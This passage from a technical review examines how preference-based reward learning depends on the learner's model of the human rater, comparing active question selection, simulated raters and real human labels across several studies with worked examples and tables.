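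Their experiments are consistent with this more hopeful result. In grid-worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error grew steadily with the simulated bias, without sudden jumps. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, trained a program to imitate them, and used the imitation as the "true" human. The inferred reward improved as they moved the learner's model of the human from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

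The two papers' findings are more compatible than their abstracts suggest. Chan and colleagues apply one default model to people with large biases and score the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. This penalises confident mistakes as heavily as the scores in bits above do. Hong and colleagues vary the size of the error in the model and measure the distance between reward parameters, which has an upper limit. A small error in the model usually does limited damage, but a learner with a badly wrong model can become very sure of the wrong reward.

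Fitting β to a person's past behaviour can partly compensate for such a bias. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, one simulated person was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, the learner scored 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of both biases. For a person who was too optimistic about outcomes, fitting β did not help.

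Comparisons do avoid one source of error, because a program that asks a person which of two clips is better at least knows what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping and high prices. In the worst cases, such a learner inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences.

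### The fitted reward depends on the questions

Hong and colleagues' reassuring result averages the rater model's error over the situations the person visits. In active learning, the learner uses the same faulty model to pick the situations. Picking them this way changes which reward it learns, as well as how quickly it learns it.

Suppose a learner asks a very large number of questions, and a share q(Q) of them are question Q. It will settle on the parameters

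$$\theta_q = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_Q q(Q)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{rater}}(\cdot \mid Q)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid Q)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the answers to a question are from the rater's real ones, and is zero when they are identical. If some θ reproduces the rater exactly, every term in the sum is zero at that θ, so the shares do not matter as long as the questions are varied enough to distinguish it from other values. If no θ does, the learner cannot fit every question exactly, and the shares determine which ones it fits well.

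Suppose a rater with β = 1 gives one point for every 10 cm between the mug and the laptop, up to 30 cm, and does not care about any distance beyond that. The learner assumes that every 10 cm is worth the same amount, w, at any distance. Each question compares two clips in which the mug's distance from the laptop differs by 10 cm.

| Questions asked | How often the rater picks the more distant clip | Fitted w |
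|---|---|---|
| All within 30 cm | 73% | 1.00 |
| Half within, half beyond | 62% | 0.47 |
| One in ten within | 52% | 0.09 |
| All beyond 30 cm | 50% | 0.00 |

Every value of w in the table is the best fit to its own set of questions, so asking more questions in the same proportions only makes the learner more certain of that value. If the robot will spend half its time near the laptop, a learner that asks random questions about typical clips will settle at about 0.47, which is wrong everywhere but is the best single value for that use. An acquisition function that selects distant clips more often will push w towards zero, and the robot will take too little care near the laptop.

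Statisticians call this active learning bias. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studied it for questions chosen by information gain, starting with fitting curves to data from a quadratic. Learners that could represent a quadratic were unharmed by the uneven choice of data points, while a learner limited to straight lines ended up with a biased fit. The bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the learner assumed noisier data. The second finding fits the advice to guess low on β, although here the assumed noise also changes which points the learner picks. Both patterns also held in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

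Their linear case also shows that when a model is linear with a fixed noise level, the most informative next point does not depend on any of the answers so far. The program could write out its whole list of questions before the first answer, and even answers that plainly contradicted the model would not change the list. In preference learning, the choice of question does depend on earlier answers, but the program interprets those answers using a model of the rater that may be wrong.

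### When information gain loses to random questions

Tang, Sloman and Kaski show that unrepresentative questions are only part of the problem. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the closest function that the learner's model can represent, and f̂ the function it has learned so far. The learner's average squared error in use splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

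The first term comes from the limits of the model, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second comes from having too little data or the wrong data. The third depends on whether these two errors are in the same direction. Suppose the best available model overestimates some value by 2. The squared error is 9 if the learned model's estimate is 1 higher still, and 1 if it is 1 lower. Tang and colleagues call the first case amplification and the second de-amplification. Information gain doesn't measure either effect, or how well the questions represent the situations in which the learner will be used.

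Tang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error. It is proportional to the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurs among the questions. If an active method asks about some situation a tenth as often as it will come up in use, the limit is at least ten times as high as it would be with representative questions. They acknowledge that they do not know how close real errors come to this limit.

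In the simplest experiment, the learner picked ten points at which to measure a quadratic curve and fitted a straight line to the results. Selection by information gain produced a larger error than random selection. It was still worse than random when a cubic term was added to the curve, and its results varied widely between runs. When the learner could represent the true curve, all the methods had similar errors. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong model can make active selection worse than random selection, but not that it can remove an advantage active selection would otherwise have.

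They then tested two repairs. The first multiplies the information gain by a factor that favours questions resembling the situations in which the learner will be used. The second adds a factor meant to favour questions where the two errors will offset each other. Nobody can calculate this offset directly without knowing the truth, so the program trains a second model that fits the data but gives different predictions from the first, and favours points where the two differ. With suitable settings, the version with both factors had the lowest error in the curve-fitting task and in two others, locating sound sources and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the sound and blood-sample tasks, its questions were also the least representative of any method's, which suggests that representativeness alone does not explain its success.

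The settings matter, however. A low weight on representativeness made both repairs worse than random questions on the cubic curve, and a high weight made the combined method worse than random in the sound-location task. Tang and colleagues leave choosing the settings automatically to future work. All their tasks use numerical measurements with simple noise, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how large its effect is for human preferences.

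### Simulated people who break the assumptions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with preferences. The paper studies moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts like each patient's time on the waiting list and number of dependants. All the raters are simulated, but Keswani and colleagues designed them to break the assumptions that active methods usually make.

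In the standard version, a simulated person gives each feature of a patient a random weight between −1 and 1 and prefers the patient with the higher weighted total. The patients have 3 to 15 features, each usually on a scale from 1 to 10. After 5 to 50 questions, the learner predicts the person's choices on 1,000 new pairs. Keswani and colleagues averaged the results of each setting over 50 simulated people.

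They compared random questions with two active methods, each of which considers 1,000 new pairs before every question. The Bayesian method picks the pair with the highest information gain, using Houlsby and colleagues' formula. The near-tie method picks the pair whose ratings under the current model are closest, much like entropy sampling with a single reward model. The same linear classifier learned from the answers for all three methods, so differences in accuracy come only from the questions.

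With stable, linear, noiseless preferences, both active methods beat random questions at every number of features tested. Keswani and colleagues then departed from this setup in one way at a time. Some simulated raters changed their preferences once, partway through. Others used a short series of if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, or let the weight of one feature depend on another, so that dependants counted for more if the patient was young. Others considered facts that the learner did not have. Keswani and colleagues gave the last two groups different kinds of noise, partly because people in an earlier kidney-allocation study had sometimes answered repeated questions inconsistently.

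| Departure from the learner's assumptions | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change early, few features | Bayesian method soon regains its lead |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 answers, ten features | Often no better than random, and sometimes worse |
| If-then rules | Bayesian method slightly ahead with many features; both level or behind with few |
| Interacting features | Both ahead only while the interactions are few |
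| Missing features | Lead shrinks as more features are missing |
| Response noise | Bayesian method stays ahead; near-tie method falls level when noise is high |
| Preference noise | Both about level with random at almost every noise level |

The late change of preference is the clearest case of active selection doing harm. Some people simplified their preferences by keeping only the feature that had mattered most to them. With five features and a change after ten answers, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within about ten more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods were about as accurate as random questions, or less accurate, for the rest of the 50 answers. Both kinds of learner have outdated answers in their data, but only the active learner uses them to choose its next question, so it keeps asking questions that would have been informative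 about the person's old preferences.

The size of the change also matters. When people went from using all the features to using their top four, both active methods recovered and beat random questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers, or discarding the first few, but a designer would need to know beforehand that preferences were likely to shift. They also expect active methods to recover after more than 50 questions, but that doesn't help anyone who chose active learning because they could ask only 50.

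The contrast between the two kinds of noise is the most useful result for interpreting simulated raters. Response noise is error added after the person has valued both patients, so it mostly affects close decisions. The Bayesian method did better than random questions even when this noise was high, taking the lead after about 20 questions at σ = 2. The near-tie method did worse, as expected, because it chooses the pairs that response noise affects most.

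With preference noise, the person's weights themselves vary from one question to the next. Each time, the person draws new weights from a bell curve around their usual ones, with variance σ²/d for d features. Some algebra shows why this is harder for an active learner to avoid. If Δx is the vector of differences between the two patients and w\* is the person's usual set of weights, the probability that the person picks the patient they would usually prefer is

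$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\;|w^*\!\cdot \Delta x|}{\sigma\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Doubling every difference between the patients doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the answer becomes no more reliable. Under response noise the same doubling would make the answer much more reliable, because the gap in value would grow while the noise stayed the same. The Bayesian method's formula assumes noise of this second kind. It therefore overrates pairs with stark contrasts when the person's weights are what varies.

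However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the same σ produces very different amounts of noise in the two cases. By a rough calculation for random pairs of patients with five features, about 12% of answers are wrong at σ = 2 with response noise, and about 30% with preference noise. Some of the lost gain may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its source. A simulation that matched the two error rates could separate these explanations. Keswani and colleagues found that active selection still helped when preference noise was small. They also found that when both kinds of noise faded as the person answered more questions, the Bayesian method did much better under response noise, but still gained under preference noise only when that noise was slight.

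Most noisy simulated raters in the active learning literature have response noise, because the Boltzmann formula adds error only after the returns are fixed. Keswani and colleagues' results suggest that information gain works best under this kind of noise. The noise in the answers given to Zhou and Biyik's learner may be closer to preference noise, since a crowd's answers would resemble those of one person whose weights keep changing.

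## How people's answers differ from a simulated rater's

Keswani and colleagues invented how their simulated people broke the learner's assumptions. To find out what real people do, researchers have to show clips to both people and a program, then compare the answers and the agents trained on them. Researchers have found four kinds of difference. People make random errors, call some pairs a tie, pay more attention to some moments of a clip than to others, and judge things that the summed reward leaves out. The usual noisy simulated rater reproduces only the random errors.

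### A crowd and an oracle on three tasks

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, one agent learned from people's answers, one from a perfect oracle's answers, and one directly from the benchmark's reward. The agents trained for 500,000 steps. Those that learned from answers received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds, with the last round at step 190,000.

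Fifty people judged each pair, and 2,033 people in 46 countries cast about 280,000 votes in total. They read a description of the task and chose the first clip, the second clip, a tie or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers threw out pairs on which "cannot tell" won.

In the first round, the agents had only moved at random and explored, so the researchers could use the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. Later clips depended on what each agent had learned. For those rounds, the researchers worked out how the oracle would have labeled each pair the crowd had judged.

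| Task | First-round labels that match | Score up to the last round (people / oracle) | Score after the last round (people / oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

An agent scores 1 if it collects as much of the benchmark's reward as an agent trained directly on that reward. Up to the last round of questions, agents trained on people's answers scored about the same as agents trained on the oracle's. The agents then trained for the remaining 310,000 steps without new answers, and the oracle's agents ended up scoring higher, with the largest gap at standing. People's labels matched the oracle's least often for running in the first round, but running had the smallest gap at the end, so the match rate is a poor guide to how well the agent will do.

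Every agent that learned from answers used ensemble disagreement to choose its questions. The study therefore measures the effect of replacing the simulated rater with people in an active learner. It doesn't measure how much active selection improves on random selection for either kind of rater, because neither answered randomly chosen questions.

### Random error and ties

Individual votes were very noisy at first. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last.

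A majority vote removes much of this noise. If each voter independently picks the better clip 60% of the time, the majority of 50 voters picks it about 90% of the time. Few projects can afford 50 votes per question, and one person's answers would contain far more random error than the majority votes this learner received.

Since the labels were majority votes, carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the 25–42% of first-round labels that did not match the oracle's. Ties explain some of the mismatches. The oracle declares a tie only when two returns are exactly equal, which never happened in the first round, so every pair the crowd called a tie counted as a mismatch. On most of the other pairs, the crowd showed only a weak preference.

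These ties can be more useful to the learner than the oracle's answers. Suppose two clips show a robot flailing on the floor, with returns of 3.1 and 3.0. The oracle picks the first clip, and the learner cannot tell whether it won by 0.1 points or 50. A tie trains the learner to give the clips equal returns, which is nearly right.

People's labels from the first round trained better agents than the oracle's did. The researchers trained each agent for 20,000 steps on those labels alone. Agents scored 0.66 with people's labels and 0.54 with the oracle's on standing, 0.87 and 0.69 on walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 on running. The running scores are probably uninformative, since even an agent trained on the true reward can hardly have learned to run in 20,000 steps. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the ties and weak preferences. That is plausible, but they did not test it by letting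 the oracle declare a tie on close pairs, as some simulated raters do.

One experiment tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs on which people agree. For standing, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave a score of 0.55, against 0.66 for a random 100. For walking, the scores were 0.56 and 0.87. The high-agreement pairs scored slightly higher only in running, at 1.08 against 1.01. The pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on every task. A learner apparently needs some pairs that people find hard to judge, but not only those.

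### When people agree with each other but not with the reward

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the oracle's agents came to perform better because people find the clips harder to judge once the robot is close to the target behaviour. Their agreement data fit this explanation poorly. People agreed with one another more as training went on, whereas their votes would scatter or turn into ties if they could no longer tell the clips apart. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the choices get easier.

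In the standing task, people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, and ties kept getting rarer. Yet over the whole of training, their answers matched the oracle's least on this task, which also ended with the largest gap in score. The most likely explanation is that people shared a standard for good standing that differed from the benchmark's reward. The researchers computed the scores from the same reward that the oracle used for its answers, so a low score could mean either that people taught the robot badly or that they taught it something the reward does not count. The study did not have people judge the finished agents, which would be needed to tell these apart.

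*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what a summed reward can miss. In one pair of clips, a four-legged robot called the ant tries to reach a goal in a maze. The scripted rater picks the clip in which the ant is closer to the goal, but the ant has flipped over in that clip, and the person picks the other one. In another pair, the person marks down a two-legged walker for falling, while the scripted rater ignores the fall. Unlike the scripted rater, the person also considers which way the ant is heading. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement across all their tasks.

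Their raters were unusual, however, because the researchers labelled the clips themselves, following written instructions. For the maze, they had to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer than the other ant. For the walker, they had to mark down a robot that was about to fall, even if it had gone further. The labels therefore show that people can apply standards that the reward lacks, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

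### Attention to part of a clip

A person may also value each moment just as the reward does but not give all the moments equal weight. Kim and colleagues built their reward model around this idea, citing psychological work on how strongly people respond to remarkable moments. In place of the plain sum of rewards, the model uses a weighted one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w_t^A\, r_t^A}}{e^{\sum_t w_t^A\, r_t^A} + e^{\sum_t w_t^B\, r_t^B}}$$

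Here r is the reward at time step t, and w is the weight of that moment in the person's judgement. The learner estimates both from the answers. The reward at each step can depend on everything in the clip so far, which lets the model treat an ant on its back differently from one about to turn a corner. If all the weights are 1 and the reward depends only on the present moment, the formula becomes the ordinary one with β = 1.

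Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for 90 steps, then falls and earns nothing for the last 10. Another robot walks more slowly and earns 0.8 points per step for all 100 steps. The returns are 90 and 80, so a perfect oracle picks the robot that falls. A person who gives the last 10 steps as much weight as the first 90 would rate the robots at 0.5 and 0.8 points per step and pick the slower one.

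In one maze, the fitted weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. This fits the idea that people judge a clip by a few critical events, but it isn't direct evidence about attention, because the program inferred the weights from the answers and nobody measured where the raters were looking. The same answers could come from a person who pays equal attention to the whole clip but considers flipping over very bad.

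A person who reacts to a fall in a clip may pick the clip with the lower return every time, even when the difference is large. The learner would then treat this consistent preference as a series of unlikely mistakes. Adding more random error to a simulated rater would not reproduce the person's behavior, because a Boltzmann-rational rater errs mostly on pairs with similar returns.

### Regret instead of return

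Regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour, offers a more precise account of what people might be judging. Knox and colleagues work it out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Let V(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation s. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in s₀, ends in s₁ and has return R is

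$$\text{regret} = V(s_0) - \big(R + V(s_1)\big)$$

The rater is then more likely to prefer the segment with the lower regret, following the same logistic curve as before. Its choice now depends on where each segment starts and ends, as well as the rewards along the way.

One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but ends up heading for an unavoidable crash. In the second, it starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −50 for a crash and −1 for a scrape. The first clip has a return of 0, because it ends before the crash, and the second has a return of −1, so an oracle that adds up rewards picks the first. The regrets are 50 and 0, so a rater who judges by regret picks the second, as most people surely would.

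To test the theory on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Each move costs a dollar or two, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. People learned these amounts and practised driving the van before they compared clips. This training controls for a problem in the walking studies, where people may have judged clips by something other than the benchmark's reward. Since the van players had all learned the reward, choices that depart from summed reward are more likely to come from how they used it.

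After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting the sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They scored each theory by its average log loss, which is lower when the theory assigns more probability to the answers people chose.

| Theory of the rater | Log loss | Typical probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
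| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts the loss into a probability (the geometric mean over all answers). Regret predicts people's answers better than summed reward does, but neither does much better than chance, partly because the average includes ties, where no theory can achieve a loss below 0.69. Even so, a simulated rater that followed the regret formula exactly would leave out much of the variation in people's answers.

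In a further test, among pairs of clips with the same difference in return, people were more likely to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with correlations of around 0.3. The start and end of a clip therefore affect people's answers separately from the rewards in between.

Learners based on either theory trained near-optimal agents when they had large sets of answers, but with small sets the regret learner did so more often. Active learning is meant for small sets, where a wrong theory of the rater may do the most damage.

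The choice of questions mattered too. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of answers solely to help the summed-reward learner. Without that batch, the learner's agent did worse than one that moved at random.

The follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that assumes people compare segments by summed reward when they actually compare them by regret. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best available action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The two formulas for people's answers therefore have the same form, so the learner learns the advantages and treats them as rewards.

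Mistaking advantages for rewards can be harmless if the learner estimates the advantages accurately, because an agent that maximizes advantage also behaves optimally under the true reward. This may help explain how people's answers can differ greatly from an oracle's and still train a similar agent. But it also means that experimenters can be misled if they score a learner by how closely its learned reward matches the true one.

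Comparisons based on summed reward can also fail to show what the agent should do. Suppose an agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward at every step turns the loss into a gain, so the agent should avoid the goal for as long as possible. But the addition raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so a rater who compares summed rewards gives the same answers, and the learner cannot tell from them whether the goal is worth reaching. Comparisons based on regret distinguish the two rewards, because the best behaviour under one is bad under the other.

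The way people judge can be changed, however. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people answer more like the learner's model. When they displayed each clip's return or regret next to it, people's answers followed the displayed quantity closely. This is impractical because it requires already knowing the reward. Training people to judge by one of the two quantities also worked well, but in a new task they no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because applying it was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

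Given these results, it is hard to define a single human rater that a simulation should copy. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' examples, a van can enter a tunnel that leads to a random exit, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. If the van enters and misses the sheep, people could reward the good result or penalise the bad decision. Which they do may depend on their instructions. The distinction between results and decisions matters less for chatbots, because most training of language models compares single replies rather than sequences of decisions. People rating chatbots can still differ from a simulated rater in other ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

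### Can simulated raters still show which method is better?

Metcalf and colleagues defend synthetic labels as a tool for developing methods and testing which parts matter. They argue that the labels match people's fairly well and that the agents perform similarly until the last round of questions. On that evidence, a simulated rater may be good enough to rule out ideas that fail. They also warn that conclusions about the end of training may not carry over to people, and that anyone using human labels should measure the quality of those labels.

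This is a reasonable defence of simulation for early work. But a developer choosing between methods needs the simulated rater to rank them in the same order as people would. Metcalf and colleagues trained only one learning method on the two kinds of label, so their results can't show whether it does. Kim and colleagues trained three, using pairs of three-second clips chosen at random rather than by active selection. Their simplest model sums a reward that depends only on the present moment. The second also sums rewards but takes the clip's history into account. The third is their own weighted model, the Preference Transformer.

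| Tasks | Labels | Simple sum | Sum with history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Both summing models did worse on human labels in all three groups of tasks, while the Preference Transformer changed little. For hopping and walking, the ranking of the methods also changed. A developer who tested only with scripted labels would have picked the sum with history, which came second on human labels, far behind the best method.

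This reversal is weaker than it looks. With scripted labels, the Preference Transformer fell behind because of a single set of hopping recordings, on which it scored 39 with a standard deviation of 29 over eight runs. About three quarters of the simple sum's drop on human labels came from another set of hopping recordings, where its score fell from 63 to 12, with a standard deviation of 30 for the lower score.

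An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, reran the Preference Transformer with the original code and human labels, and it scored 60 instead of 85 on that second set of hopping recordings. This difference is larger than most of the differences between human and scripted labels in the table. They also found a bug in the maze benchmark. The recordings have many different goals, but the test always uses the same one. When they fixed this, the score of a standard method trained on the true reward fell from 62 to 1.5 in one of the mazes. Though noisy, the hopping and walking results are therefore better evidence than the maze results.

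An and colleagues also compared human and scripted labels. Their own method, which learns behaviour from preferences without a reward model, gave similar results with both, as did the standard Preference Transformer. But when they combined the Preference Transformer's reward with a different training algorithm, the combination did much worse on scripted labels than on human ones. Scripted labels are therefore not always easier to learn from, and the effect of changing the rater depends on the rest of the system.

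In a more recent comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a small overall difference between scripted and human labels. Their program uses a video model to measure how similar clips are, and predicts the labels of thousands of pairs from ten labelled ones. Across seven sets of recordings, the agents scored an average of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The human labels for hopping and walking came from Kim and colleagues, and four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm clips.

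The whole drop came from the two-legged walker, where scores fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one set of recordings and from 66.3 to 59.4 on the other. On the other five sets, scores averaged 75.2 with scripted labels and 75.6 with human ones. Four of those five are robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or a drawer. People's judgments may well match a reward function more closely on whether a drawer is open than on what counts as good walking, but seven sets of recordings are too few to establish this.

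The benchmark also makes differences between raters look smaller than they are, because an agent can do well by copying good recordings, whatever the reward. Luu and colleagues report that agents trained with a reward of zero at every step averaged about 54 on these seven sets, while agents trained with the true reward averaged about 82. The labels can therefore change the score by only about 28 points, and a drop of 3.1 is about a ninth of that. On one of the walker sets, agents trained with zero reward scored 100.7, higher than the 90.8 for agents trained on human labels.

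Luu and colleagues left another set of hopping recordings out of this comparison because no method worked on it with scripted labels, even in large numbers. Their main experiments used human labels for that set. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on the same set, the simple sum failed with human labels and did fairly well with scripted ones. The two groups had opposite problems with the same recordings, so implementation details probably matter as much as the rater does.

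All these comparisons use tasks for which somebody has already written a reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, argue that unsolved real problems have no simulated teacher. They therefore built a system for learning from people's preferences and, in a study with 18 users, compared human and simulated teachers' choices and the behaviour of the resulting agents.

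Kim and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, a task for which a reward would be difficult to write, by asking people 300 questions. The robot learned the flip with the Preference Transformer but not with a reward that depends only on the present moment, because such a reward cannot reflect how many times the robot has already turned. A simulated rater that adds up such a reward would have the same problem, so it could not have replaced the people who answered.

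## How active selection changes the questions people must answer

People answer less reliably when two clips look about equally good. They hesitate, call a tie, or give different answers on different days. An active method that favours such pairs can therefore get worse answers than random selection would get from the same people.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of pairs with return gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Random selection draws all three kinds, while entropy sampling with an accurate reward model picks only the pairs with a gap of 0.1. The table shows how often three simulated raters would pick the worse clip.

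| Simulated rater | Errors on random pairs | Errors on the closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0% | 0% |
| Flips 12% of its answers, whatever the pair | 12% | 12% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 7 | 12% | 33% |

Error rates on random pairs would not distinguish the last two raters, but only the Boltzmann-rational one gives the active learner worse answers than it gives the random learner. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes labelling simulations for treating every item as equally easy, even though items that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

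As the mug example showed, a question can be easy for a person even when the learner finds the answer hard to predict. Whether active selection makes questions harder for people depends on whether its score separates the learner's uncertainty from the person's.

### Volume removal and identical options

Volume removal, a popular method in robotics, does not separate them. The learner multiplies the probability of each candidate set of reward weights by the probability that a person with those weights would give the answer it received. The total probability shrinks, and volume removal picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage. If p̄ is the learner's average prediction that the person will pick the first of two clips, that answer removes 1 − p̄ of the total and the other answer removes p̄. The expected amount removed is

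$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

The share of total probability that an answer is expected to remove is largest, at one half, when p̄, the candidates' average predicted probability of one of the two answers, is 0.5. If the two clips are identical, every candidate predicts a 50/50 answer, so the question gets the highest possible score. But either answer halves the probability of every candidate, which leaves their proportions unchanged and teaches the learner nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical options also maximize the score when a question has more than two options.

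The score depends only on p̄, so for pairs of clips it gives the same ranking as the entropy of the average prediction. Both questions about the mug get the same score as a pair of identical clips. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best-scoring question usually gets stuck on a more useful one.

Even when the options differ, they may be too close for a person to judge. In one example, a robot has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the person may have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out half the range. If people prefer whichever speed is nearer their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 would also divide the range at 5, and most people could answer it.

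### Information gain and easier questions

Information gain avoids this failure by subtracting the expected unpredictability of the person's answer. Identical clips therefore score zero, the lowest possible value. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 random sets of reward weights. Information gain learned faster on all four.

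They also tried letting the simulated rater answer "about equal". With their settings, it would give that answer 46% of the time when the returns were the same and 22% when they differed by 2. This option reduced wrong answers for both methods and meant identical clips were no longer the best question for volume removal. Information gain still learned faster than volume removal.

The simulated raters gave far fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, but only slightly fewer than to random questions. This error count is the paper's only comparison with random selection.

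Bıyık and colleagues then tested the two methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve answered questions about a Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm, reaching around obstacles. Each participant first ranked the task's features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions per task in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. After each answer, they rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

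People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs they could not tell apart, and information gain produced significantly fewer in the driving and tossing tasks. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched behaviour trained on each learned reward and preferred the behaviour trained on the information-gain reward.

These results are good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal, but volume removal is a weak baseline because it favors near-identical pairs. The user studies included no randomly chosen questions, so they do not show whether people find information-gain questions easier to answer than random ones, or whether the robot would have learned as well from random ones.

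Even information gain tends to ask harder questions as the learner improves. Suppose two candidate sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, remain, and they predict opposite answers to a question. If Δx is the difference between the clips' features, the return gap under the first candidate satisfies

$$|w_1 \cdot \Delta x| \;\le\; |(w_1 - w_2)\cdot \Delta x| \;\le\; \lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert$$

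and the same limit holds for the second. If the candidates are 0.1 apart and the feature difference has length 3, the gap is at most 0.3, and a rater with β = 1 picks the better clip at most 57% of the time. This fits Bıyık and colleagues' observation that information gain asked particularly easy questions at the start.

The penalty for hard questions comes from the Boltzmann formula, in which a question is harder when the two clips have closer returns. People may also struggle because the clips look alike. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *DAPPER*: a person may see clearly how two robot gaits differ and still find them equally good or bad. Clips can also look alike but differ in return if the reward depends on something hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore includes simulated raters that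 make more mistakes when the clips are similar.

### Repeated questions about kidney patients

Researchers can measure how reliability varies with the question by asking people the same questions several times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with choices about which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three were meant to be clear cases and three controversial.

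The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who gave at least 300.

| Repeated pairs in the larger study | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear cases | above 99% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Three controversial cases | 53–72% | 86–88% |

In this study, people gave something other than their usual answer to the controversial pairs 12–14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the overall range at around 10–18%. Individuals ranged from always giving the same answer to choosing each option half the time.

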